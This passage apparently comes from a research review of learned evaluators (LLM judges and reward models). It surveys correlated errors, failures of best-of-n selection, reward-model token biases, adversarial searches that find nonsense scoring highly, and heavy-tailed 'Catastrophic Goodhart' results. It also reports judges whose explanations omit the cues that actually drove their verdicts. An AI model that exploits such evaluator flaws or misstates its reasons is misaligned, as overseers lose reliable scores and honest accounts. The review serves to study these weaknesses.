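Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of k errors has variance v × (1 + (k − 1) × c) / k. The average of n independent errors has variance v/n. Setting these variances equal and solving for n gives the formula. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges when c is 0 and to one when c is 1. As k grows, n approaches 1/c but never exceeds it.

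*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The nine judges were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

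The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94%. Some correlation is natural, because items that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for all of them, but difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

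The result was similar when the judges chose between two chatbot responses, which is the task reward models learn. The nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time with a ninth of the computing. But a developer couldn't be sure of picking that judge without labels showing the right answers.

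Errors were only slightly less correlated between judges from different companies (about 0.39 on average) than between judges from the same company (about 0.44). Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall correlation to 0.46. Most of the models Kohli tested date from 2024 and 2025, but Rao and Callison-Burch found shared errors in much newer ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) was somewhat more favorable to panels, finding that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Judges whose training differed only in its random seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models, so variety did help in this test. The paper also warns against the common mistake of treating each judge's vote as an independent observation. When ten judges compare 100 pairs of responses, analyzing the 1,000 votes this way makes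 the result look far more certain than it is. Counting each pair once avoids the problem.

Kohli reports that people share fewer errors and estimates that a panel of ten would be worth four to six independent raters. The estimate probably favors people, because Kohli drew the human labels from the same pool of 100 raters that decided the right answer. If most of the 100 made the same mistake, Kohli treated it as the right answer and counted the raters who avoided it as wrong. Detecting such a mistake would require an outcome that doesn't depend on opinion.

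### Choosing among answers to one question

An evaluator can also look good just by telling easy questions from hard ones. Suppose two responses to an easy question deserve 9 and 8, and two responses to a hard one deserve 3 and 2. An evaluator scores the first pair 8 and 9 and the second pair 2 and 3. Across all four responses, its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the right ones, even though it prefers the worse response on both questions.

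A lender applies the same cutoff to all applicants, so it needs a score that tracks risk across the whole population. Developers, by contrast, often use an evaluator to choose the best of several responses to one prompt. Training can depend on such comparisons too, since the procedure Liu and colleagues used scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares GPT-5's scores with a set of reference scores on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each question had four responses, which GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. The overall correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47, but about four-fifths of the variation in the reference scores lay between questions. Subtracting each question's average from both sets reduced the correlation to 0.27.

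Landesberg then measured how much the judge improved on random choice, as a share of the possible gain. If random choices have an average quality of 0.70, the best possible choices 0.80 and the judge's choices 0.73, the judge has captured 30% of the possible gain. GPT-5 captured 21.0%. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

Tied scores caused much of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same question got the same score 67% of the time. When Landesberg instead showed GPT-5 two responses together and asked which was better, ties became rare. On 7,000 matched pairs, the captured gain rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparisons.

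That improvement may not carry over to longer lists. In a small test where judges compared every pair among four responses, comparing did worse than scoring each response separately. GPT-4.1-mini's captured gain fell from 26.2% to 12.3% on 100 questions, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6% on 40. In a larger test where judges compared only some of the pairs, comparisons were an improvement for four responses. The evidence for direct comparison is therefore good with two responses but mixed with four.

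These figures may not measure agreement with people. The reference scores appear to come from a benchmark in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used GPT-5 as the reference instead of human raters. If so, GPT-5 produced both the scores being tested and the scores they were compared with. Landesberg found a smaller gap, however, on 512 mathematics problems, where a response is either right or wrong. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within a problem, and the judge captured 30% of the possible gain.

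The judges differed widely. On a shared sample of 500 questions, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within questions and captured 69% of the possible gain, while Llama 3.3 had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 19%. For all five judges in that comparison, the overall correlation was higher than the correlation within questions, and the choice of test responses can widen that gap. Adding responses from a model instructed to be unhelpful raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without changing its ability to rank the good responses.

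### New models and new questions

When Meehl asked for tests on new cases, he could usually assume that the new cases came from the same kind of population as the old ones. The population that learned evaluators judge keeps changing, because developers release new models and people ask new questions. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied both changes using problems with known answers, so rating conventions can't explain its results.

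The researchers trained nine judges, using three language models and three training methods. Each judge read two responses to a difficult mathematics problem and had to pick the right one. The responses came from an older group of models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems and a newer group that solved 42% to 50%.

After training on the older models' responses, all nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Unfamiliarity accounts for at least part of this drop, because judges trained on the newer responses were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them. The newer models' mistakes might also be harder to spot. However, eight of the nine judges trained on the newer responses did worse on the older ones, even though the older models were weaker.

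Accuracy fell more on unfamiliar questions. Singh and colleagues tested the judges on new responses to problems from their training and to problems outside it. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points, presumably because the judges had learned something about the answers to particular problems during training. A developer who tests a judge with new responses to old questions will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new questions.

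Lenders refit their scorecards when the population changes, and Singh and colleagues tested a similar remedy for one training method. They continued training the older judges on newer responses, which narrowed the drop for all three. The judges were small models from 2024 and early 2025, so the effects may differ in size for the much larger models that developers now prompt as judges.

Reward models have a similar weakness. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a test in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% after researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. The random words may have damaged the better response more than the worse one, making the original label wrong. Translating the prompts into other languages, which shouldn't change which response is better, lowered accuracy by only two points.

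Evaluators with a narrow purpose can do well within it, but a good result on one part of the task may not carry over to another. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on difficult pairs of translations. For translations from English into Chinese, it agreed with human preferences 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. For translations from Chinese into English, it agreed only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

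A scorecard can't process a case that lacks the facts it requires, which gives its user a crude warning. For example, a lender can't use a credit card scorecard for a shopping center loan, because the scorecard requires the applicant's time in their current job. Someone has to notice the problem and find another method. A reward model will score the loan application, a poem or a page of random letters without any such warning.

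The scorecard's protection is also limited, because an applicant with a new kind of unstable job can still fill in every field. But an applicant can be unusual in only a few ways on a form with four fields. Text can vary in far more ways, some of which raise the score. Landesberg and Narayan adjusted a judge's scores to match reference scores for one model's responses. The adjustment also worked for three similar models, but the adjusted scores for a deliberately unhelpful model were too high by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They discovered this only by collecting new reference scores for its responses.

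## Experiments on what learned evaluators reward

A bank examiner can learn what a scorecard rewards by reading it. The four-row scorecard from the opening example allows only 36 applications (3 × 2 × 2 × 3), so the examiner could list every possible score. Reading a learned evaluator is much less informative, so researchers change the text it scores and see whether the score changes.

### Changing the meaning or only the wording

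*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language-model judges across four domains. The judges had to grade whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence.

1. A language model makes one small edit to a sentence. Some edits make the sentence claim more, and others change only its wording or format.
2. A model from a different family checks that the edit changed nothing else.
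3. Three people, who don't know which sentence is the original, say whether either one claims more than the evidence supports.
4. The judges, from other families again, grade the sentences, and the researchers apply a cutoff to turn the grades into verdicts.

People labeled 478 pairs. The researchers kept the 246 edits to meaning and 96 edits to surface form for which most labels matched the edit's intended effect.

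Invariance is the share of surface edits that leave a judge's verdict unchanged. Sensitivity is the share of meaning edits that change it. A perfect judge would score 1 on both. A judge that gave every sentence the same verdict would score 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, so high invariance alone doesn't show that a judge measures anything.

Moving the cutoff can raise one measure and lower the other, so the researchers compared the judges at cutoffs where each had an invariance of at least 0.90. On average, the judges kept the same verdict for 94.5% of the surface edits (invariance) but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that changed the meaning (sensitivity). The table gives the results by type of edit, with made-up examples.

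| Edit | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "some patients" becomes "all patients" | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighboring subject | "knee pain" becomes "knee and back pain" | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | "at high doses" disappears | 37.9% |
| One observation made general | "reduced pain" becomes "reduces pain" | 35.8% |
| Wider population | "older women" becomes "women" | 29.9% |
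| Intensifier added | "reduces" becomes "substantially reduces" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "may reduce" becomes "reduces" | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | the condition moves to the end | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | "helps with" becomes "alleviates" | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | a phrase becomes bold | 2.9% |

Edits that widened what a claim covers changed 38.3% of verdicts, while edits that made it sound more certain, such as removing "may", changed only 26.2%. The widening edits changed more verdicts for all seven judges, though for one the difference was close to zero.

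The judges responded to meaning, since they changed their verdicts about six times as often for meaning edits as for surface edits. Sensitivity varied widely between judges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.561 and Llama 4 Scout at 0.093. All seven were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better. Some edits may also have changed a judge's score without pushing it past the cutoff, and even a small difference in score can affect the policy in training.

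The invariance figure, however, is probably too favorable. The researchers dropped two planned surface edits that added words, because the three people disagreed too often about whether the extra words changed the claim. The 0.945 therefore covers only reordering, formality and formatting, and not padding, which had raised the marks e-rater gave essays.

Chen and colleagues also measured how well a program could predict published preference labels from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the program picked the response that people had voted for in 67.4% of pairs. On three benchmarks for reward models, it picked the right response in 55% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Strings of characters carry a little content, so the program had some information about meaning. Even so, an evaluator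 that matches two-thirds of such votes may have learned little more than which style people like.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Each of these edits tests something the researchers already suspected, but an exhaustive search can also find preferences that nobody thought to look for. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran such a search on ten leading reward models that anyone can download. They paired the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with every token in each model's vocabulary. Tokens are the units of text a model can read or write, including whole words, parts of words, emoji and scraps of computer code. Reward models built on Meta's Llama had about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma had about 256,000. The researchers recorded the reward for each token and ranked the tokens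 by reward.

Two models from the same developer gave quite different lists. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest scores went to fragments of code. Both also put words for minority groups, such as "blacks" or "homosexuals", near the bottom. The researchers suspect that the models learned to penalize these words themselves because they appear mostly in the rejected responses in the training data. On a scorecard, an examiner would immediately see a row that penalized such words.

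In most of the ten models, common words also got higher scores than rare ones, whereas e-rater rewards rarer words. Part of this pattern arises because positive words are more common. When the researchers controlled for each word's emotional tone, the pattern remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question.

Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from a website where more than 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. The visitors' choices gave one ranking of more than 7,000 items, and each model's scores gave another. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between a model and the visitors and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model and the visitors therefore agreed on the order of about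 65% of pairs, and two models agreed on about 78%. "Black people" ranked around 200th for the visitors and about 6,600th on average for the models.

These visitors were volunteers who also saw pictures, and they weren't the people whose preferences had trained the models, so we can't conclude from the gap between them and the models that a reward model misrepresents its own raters. The differences among the models are more informative, because developers often treat one high-ranking reward model as a substitute for another. On the same items, five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

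Longer answers are too numerous to score one by one, so the researchers started from a filler text, swapped tokens one at a time and kept swaps that raised the score. For the Gemma-based model, the best single token had scored 4.6, but the search found a three-token answer, "LIFE" with some formatting marks, that scored 9.4. When the question no longer asked for one word, one of the highest-scoring answers included the phrase "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The search required only access to the model's parameters, whereas Perelman's students needed weeks and a published description of e-rater to produce high-scoring nonsense.

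### The same labels on different base models

The contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" is odd because the developer had trained both models on the same preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the contrast came from the base model, the language model that a developer turns into a reward model. They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (success, freedom, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship). Across 27 versions of the "greatest thing" question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed across 27 versions that asked about the worst thing.

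Ten models from various developers differ in many ways besides their base, so the researchers trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same 77,000 preferences and identical settings for both. They repeated the exhaustive search every thousand training steps. The gap in agency and communion words was widest at the start and narrowed for about the first third of training. It then stopped narrowing and was still there at the end.

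Training on more labels reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma reward models. The researchers trained pairs of models on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from a different dataset, and mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's Llama and Gemma models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences, although that team had used a method designed to preserve more of the base model.

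The difference was already present in the base models. In theory, training a policy on a reward multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential function of its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The calculation also works backward. For any two language models, one can compute the reward that would turn the first into the second, which is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, apart from a constant for each prompt. Christian and colleagues weighted this by how likely the word is:

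score = ½ (p + q) × ln(q / p)

Here p is the probability of a word under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 40%, the score is 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35. Without the weight, a code fragment with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama would score 6.9 and top the list, even though both models would almost never produce it. The weight reduces that score to nearly zero.

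In the real comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" ranked first and only a formatting mark ranked below "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller versions. The same split appeared in the original models' probabilities, before developers trained them to follow instructions.

The two reward models in this experiment were trained on the same choices by the same raters, so the difference between them came from the text their base models had learned from earlier, or from how developers had trained those base models. A reward model therefore doesn't represent only the preferences of its raters, though developers often describe it that way. By contrast, a lender that fits a logistic regression twice to the same facts about the same accounts gets the same points both times, whatever numbers the computer starts from.

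The closest actuarial parallel is credibility weighting, in which an insurer with few records for a class of vans relies mainly on the average for all vans. A reward model with few relevant labels likewise seems to rely on its base model, and less so as labels accumulate. But the insurer chooses that average and knows how much weight it gets, while a reward model can inherit a preference, such as one for freedom over love, that nobody chose and whose weight the developer can't look up.

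The finding may not generalize to other questions. Few labelers have ever compared one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, so one would expect the labels to matter least there. On a question like whether a summary is accurate, the labels may well outweigh the base model's influence. The researchers also did not train policies on their reward models, so it is unclear how much of the difference would reach a chatbot's users.

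### Whether evaluators favor their own output

A language model can also end up judging its own text. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own output and sometimes increased it.

It is easy to overestimate a judge's self-preference without checking the quality of the responses. A judge that picks its own responses 60% of the time is unbiased if they are better 60% of the time. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) noticed in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that judges often preferred summaries by language models to summaries by older software, and concluded that many of the language models' summaries were better.

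Human work of a known standard would allow a stricter test. The research group Epoch AI has models do tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard. If one of those models preferred its own output to staff work that met it, quality couldn't explain the choice. The model might still favor AI output in general rather than its own, so it would also have to compare its output with equally good output from other models.

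Self-preference is also easy to miss. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, a study from November, had three judges rate explanations written by 20 models. When the researchers left out each judge's own explanations, no measure of the judges' accuracy changed by more than 0.005, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a judge's own explanations made up only about a twentieth of what it rated, so even a strong bias would hardly have affected these figures.

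### Whether a judge's explanation gives its reasons

Language-model judges usually explain their scores, and the explanations can read much like the letters American lenders must send to applicants they refuse. A lender takes its reasons from the arithmetic that produced the score, so anyone with the scorecard can check them. If the letter cites "length of residence", the applicant with 50 points would have had 60, and a loan, after two years at the same address. A judge writes its explanation by predicting likely text, which doesn't guarantee that the features it mentions affected the score.

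A judge's explanation can influence its rating only if it comes first, as it does in the MT-Bench templates. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), several studies found that judges agree better with people when they write out their reasoning, but none of these studies tested whether the score was really based on that reasoning. The paper also warns that fluent explanations make a judge look valid even when it is wrong.

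Tapwal and colleagues tried to test whether labels that should not matter would change a judge's verdict. A language model wrote two summaries with the same content, and five small AI judges chose the better one and explained why. The researchers changed only the labels saying whether a language model or older software had written the summaries. In one version, a judge gave its verdict after seeing false labels and then saw the true ones. The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of these cases, but in only 5% to 22% when they had to commit to their evidence in writing before choosing.

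The summaries' content did not change between the two verdicts, so an explanation that credits the content for both must be incomplete. But the test was unusually easy to fail, because the summaries were nearly equivalent and the judges, which almost never called a tie under the standard instructions, had no good reason for either choice. The study also did not include a condition in which the judges reconsidered without new labels, and some might have changed their verdicts anyway.

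Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict didn't, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). These figures are hard to take literally, because under the paper's formula anything above 0.5 means that two explanations have less in common than unrelated texts. That would be strange for two accounts of the same choice.

In a more direct 2025 study, which Chen and colleagues summarize, Arash Marioriyad and colleagues inserted irrelevant cues into what the judges read. The judges' verdicts followed the cues, but their explanations never mentioned them. A lender that explained its decisions this way would break the rule against omitting a principal reason.

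Such explanations could easily mislead the people checking them, and other judges too. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations that told people why a system had denied their requests. The researchers could work out exactly whether changing the facts an explanation named would have reversed the denial. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges rated 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. But their ratings barely distinguished explanations that would have helped from those that wouldn't. In random pairs of one helpful and one unhelpful explanation, the helpful one got the higher rating only 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half.

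The wording of the question made a large difference. When the researchers asked whether changing exactly those facts would get the request approved, one judge's figure rose to 97%. A developer can test a judge's explanation of its own score in a similar way. If the explanation is that a response lost points for lacking an example, the developer can add one and use the judge to rescore the response. If the score stays the same, the missing example was probably not the reason.

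### Human experts are opaque too

Defenders of learned evaluators can fairly reply that nobody can read an expert's criteria either. Einhorn's pathologists could rate nine features of a slide, but their overall ratings didn't reveal how they had combined those features. Goldberg had to fit weighted sums to his psychologists' ratings to find out what they responded to, much as the experiments described here do with learned evaluators. A loan officer may also be sincere but wrong about the reasons for a decision. Opacity is therefore a reason to prefer a scorecard to a learned evaluator where a scorecard can do the job, but it isn't a reason to prefer a person.

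Learned evaluators are also much easier to experiment on. Goldberg had 861 profiles for each psychologist, whereas the exhaustive search collected up to 256,000 scores from one model for a single question. A model doesn't get tired or remember the previous version of a sentence, so researchers can change one word and attribute any difference in score to that word. They can also retrain the model from a different starting point, which is impossible with a psychologist.

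That advantage has limits. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token answers, so researchers can only test a sample of ordinary responses, and may miss the ones a policy later learns to produce. Some judges are also inconsistent. When Chen and colleagues had the judges regrade the same sentence, with settings that should remove randomness, the share of identical grades ranged from 41% to 100%. They also found that companies may run slightly different versions of a model under the same name, so results for one version may not hold for another.

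Deciding what the score should have been takes more work than collecting the scores. Sorting 256,000 tokens by reward takes only computing time, but the ranking doesn't show whether "freedom" should be above "love". Three people had to read all 478 pairs and agree on which sentences were overstated before Chen and colleagues could call any unchanged verdict a mistake.

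## Formal results on pooled raters and on optimized scores

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, not just a sample of responses as an experiment does. Its value therefore depends on how closely real raters, evaluators and policies match those assumptions.

### One score for raters who disagree

A reward model gives each response a single number, but the people who labeled its training data may have wanted different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's income or interpretation of the instructions. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry score to such labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning a comparison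 with another response.

Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, although 60% of labelers prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C. Fitting the model to the win rates gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. It therefore predicts that 58% of labelers prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

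The proof uses the fact that training raises a response's score if the response wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if the response wins less often. The scores stop changing when each response's predicted win rates have the same total as its actual win rates. Of two responses, the one with the higher score has a better predicted chance of beating any other response, and a better than even predicted chance of beating the lower-scoring one. Its predicted total is therefore higher, so its actual total is higher too.

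The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score that can take any value for each response. A neural network can't set every score separately, so a real reward model will follow the Borda order only roughly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives a version for pairs that are not drawn uniformly, in which wins against common responses count for more. If A and B are equally common in the example, B comes first only when C makes up more than a fifth of the responses. So a developer could reverse the order of A and B by collecting more copies of C, which every labeler considers worse than B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a similar weakness of Borda count, that adding near-copies of an option can change the winner.

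Ranking B first may be right. Forty percent of labelers rank A last, while none rank B last, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* defends Borda count as favoring compromises over polarizing responses. A company that gives every customer the same chatbot might reasonably want such compromises.

The result is harder to defend when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose an answer without the grant information is worth 10 to everyone, while an answer with it is worth 9 to the 80% with high incomes and 60 to the other 20%. Including the information raises the average from 10 to 19.2, but 80% of the labels favor leaving it out. *Distortion of AI Alignment*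 (2025) measures such losses as the best achievable average divided by the trained policy's average, which is 1.92 here if the policy omits the information.

If the grant information made the answer worth only 12 to low-income students, the average would fall to 9.6 and leaving the information out would be right. The labels would be the same in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can determine which answer is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. They also show that the fitted scores rank responses by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. That condition fails here because the grant information affects the two groups in opposite ways.

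Borda count also gives labelers a reason to misreport. If the 60% who want A claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with 1.2. Paid contractors have little reason to try this, but customers rating a chatbot they use every day might.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that limits how far the theorem applies. Reward fitting does respect majorities when only one person labels each comparison. The "majority" for a pair is then that person's choice, so the guarantee seems to cover the labels a developer collected, not the wider population.

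A lender also pools people who differ in ways it didn't record, but it pools repayments instead of comparisons. If 90% of borrowers with a certain score repay, 90% is the right figure for that group, whatever their hidden differences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on numerical ratings would likewise estimate the average rating, although one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5.

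The lender's other advantage is that someone set the scorecard's weights, and an examiner can ask that person to defend them. Borda count follows from the formula used in training, so a developer doesn't have to choose it and may not know it is there. But a scorecard isn't neutral either, because someone decided what counts as a bad account. People can easily overlook such a choice even when it is written down, as happened at the hospitals that used predicted cost as a measure of medical need.

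### Replies to the Borda result

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose modeling the spread of opinion about each response as well as the average. In one version, every response gets a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the chance that a labeler prefers A to B is

Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in parentheses. A developer can then be cautious and rank responses by a low percentile instead of the mean. If one response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the first has the higher mean. But its 1st percentile is −2.65 and the second's is −0.16, so the cautious rule picks the second.

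They tested this on a dataset in which some labelers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The test prompts were written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and each came with one safe and one harmful response. The version in the table gives each response a probability for every level on a scale, instead of a mean and a standard deviation.

| Labels used for training | What ranked the responses | Preferred the harmful response | Matched labels on helpfulness |
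|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean of the spread | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | 1st percentile of the spread | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the mean did worse than the single score, so modeling the spread did not help by itself. The improvement came from the cautious rule. The spread was also useful for diagnosis. The responses explained a 0.63 share of the variation for the helpfulness labels and 0.53 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.41 for the mixture. A developer could notice a drop like that without knowing which labeler had followed which instructions.

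Penalizing answers that labelers disagree about is cautious, but it still involves choosing whose opinion counts. Labelers also disagree about the Pell Grant information, so this penalty would probably make the chatbot even less likely to mention it.

Other proposals change the voting rule. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a way of fitting rewards that always gives the top rank to a response that beats every other by a majority, as A does in the example. Such a response does not always exist. If three equal groups rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Any single score must contradict at least one of those majorities.

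*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a policy that reflects groups in proportion to their size. In the first example, the policy might give response A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. That seems fair for matters of taste, but for medical advice the answer would depend on chance.

### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. Suppose each score is the sum of the response's true quality and an error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

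Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of the top score. The expected quality of the chosen response is therefore about 1.77. Choosing directly by quality would give an expected quality of 2.51, and choosing at random would give 0.

Credibility weighting gives the same answer. If the true averages and the errors have equal variance, Z is 0.5, and an insurer would count only half of any departure from the overall average. A developer who treats the score of 3.55 as the response's quality will overestimate it, but choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random. Choosing from more responses raises expected quality further, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 has an expected quality of 2.72.

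### When large errors are not rare enough

That reassuring result depends on large errors being extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then responses with extreme scores are no better on average than other responses.

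For example, a response that scores 10 could combine a quality of 5 with an error of 5, or a quality of 0 with an error of 10. A quality of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a quality of 0. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is about 19 quadrillion times less likely than an error of 5, so the even split is far more likely. If instead the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/x², an error of 10 is only eight times less likely than an error of 5, and the most likely explanation of the score is a huge error on an ordinary response.

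Large errors can strongly affect best-of-n even if very few responses have them. Suppose one response in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the evaluator that adds thousands of points regardless of quality, while the other 999 have normal errors as before. The bonuses vary so much in size that the response with the largest one always wins.

| Responses to choose from | Chance that none triggers the flaw | Expected quality with the flaw | Expected quality without it |
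|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.84 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 0.00 | 2.72 |

An agreement study would almost certainly miss this flaw, because it only lowers the rate at which the evaluator picks the better of two random responses from 75% to 74.95%. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Whether or Where?* that a fault confined to a small fraction of scores at the top has little effect on best-of-n until the number of responses approaches one divided by that fraction. A developer who sees quality rise as the number of responses grows to 100 therefore can't assume that it will keep rising up to 10,000.

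Gui and colleagues also analyze the case where quality has a maximum, as when a program either works or fails. Quality keeps rising toward the maximum if errors are normally distributed, levels off below it if the tail of the errors falls exponentially, and eventually returns to the average if the tail is heavier.

Even normal errors can cause trouble if they are larger for bad responses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems with right and wrong answers and gives a formula for roughly how many responses it takes before the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one:

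n = exp((difference in average scores)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose right answers score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.3, n is about 260, and if it is 1.5, n is about 7. The evaluator scores the right answer higher in 73% of pairs in the first case and 71% in the second, so two evaluators with nearly the same accuracy can have very different safe limits.

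Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models and mostly found scores that looked normally distributed. One model was a version of Starling, which they tested on 16,000 texts written by a language model. But they measured scores rather than errors, and they say the errors probably depend on quality. Gui and colleagues' results suggest that this limitation matters. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with known right answers. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses were worse than average, and all six involved writing programs. With a Starling model, probably the same one, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

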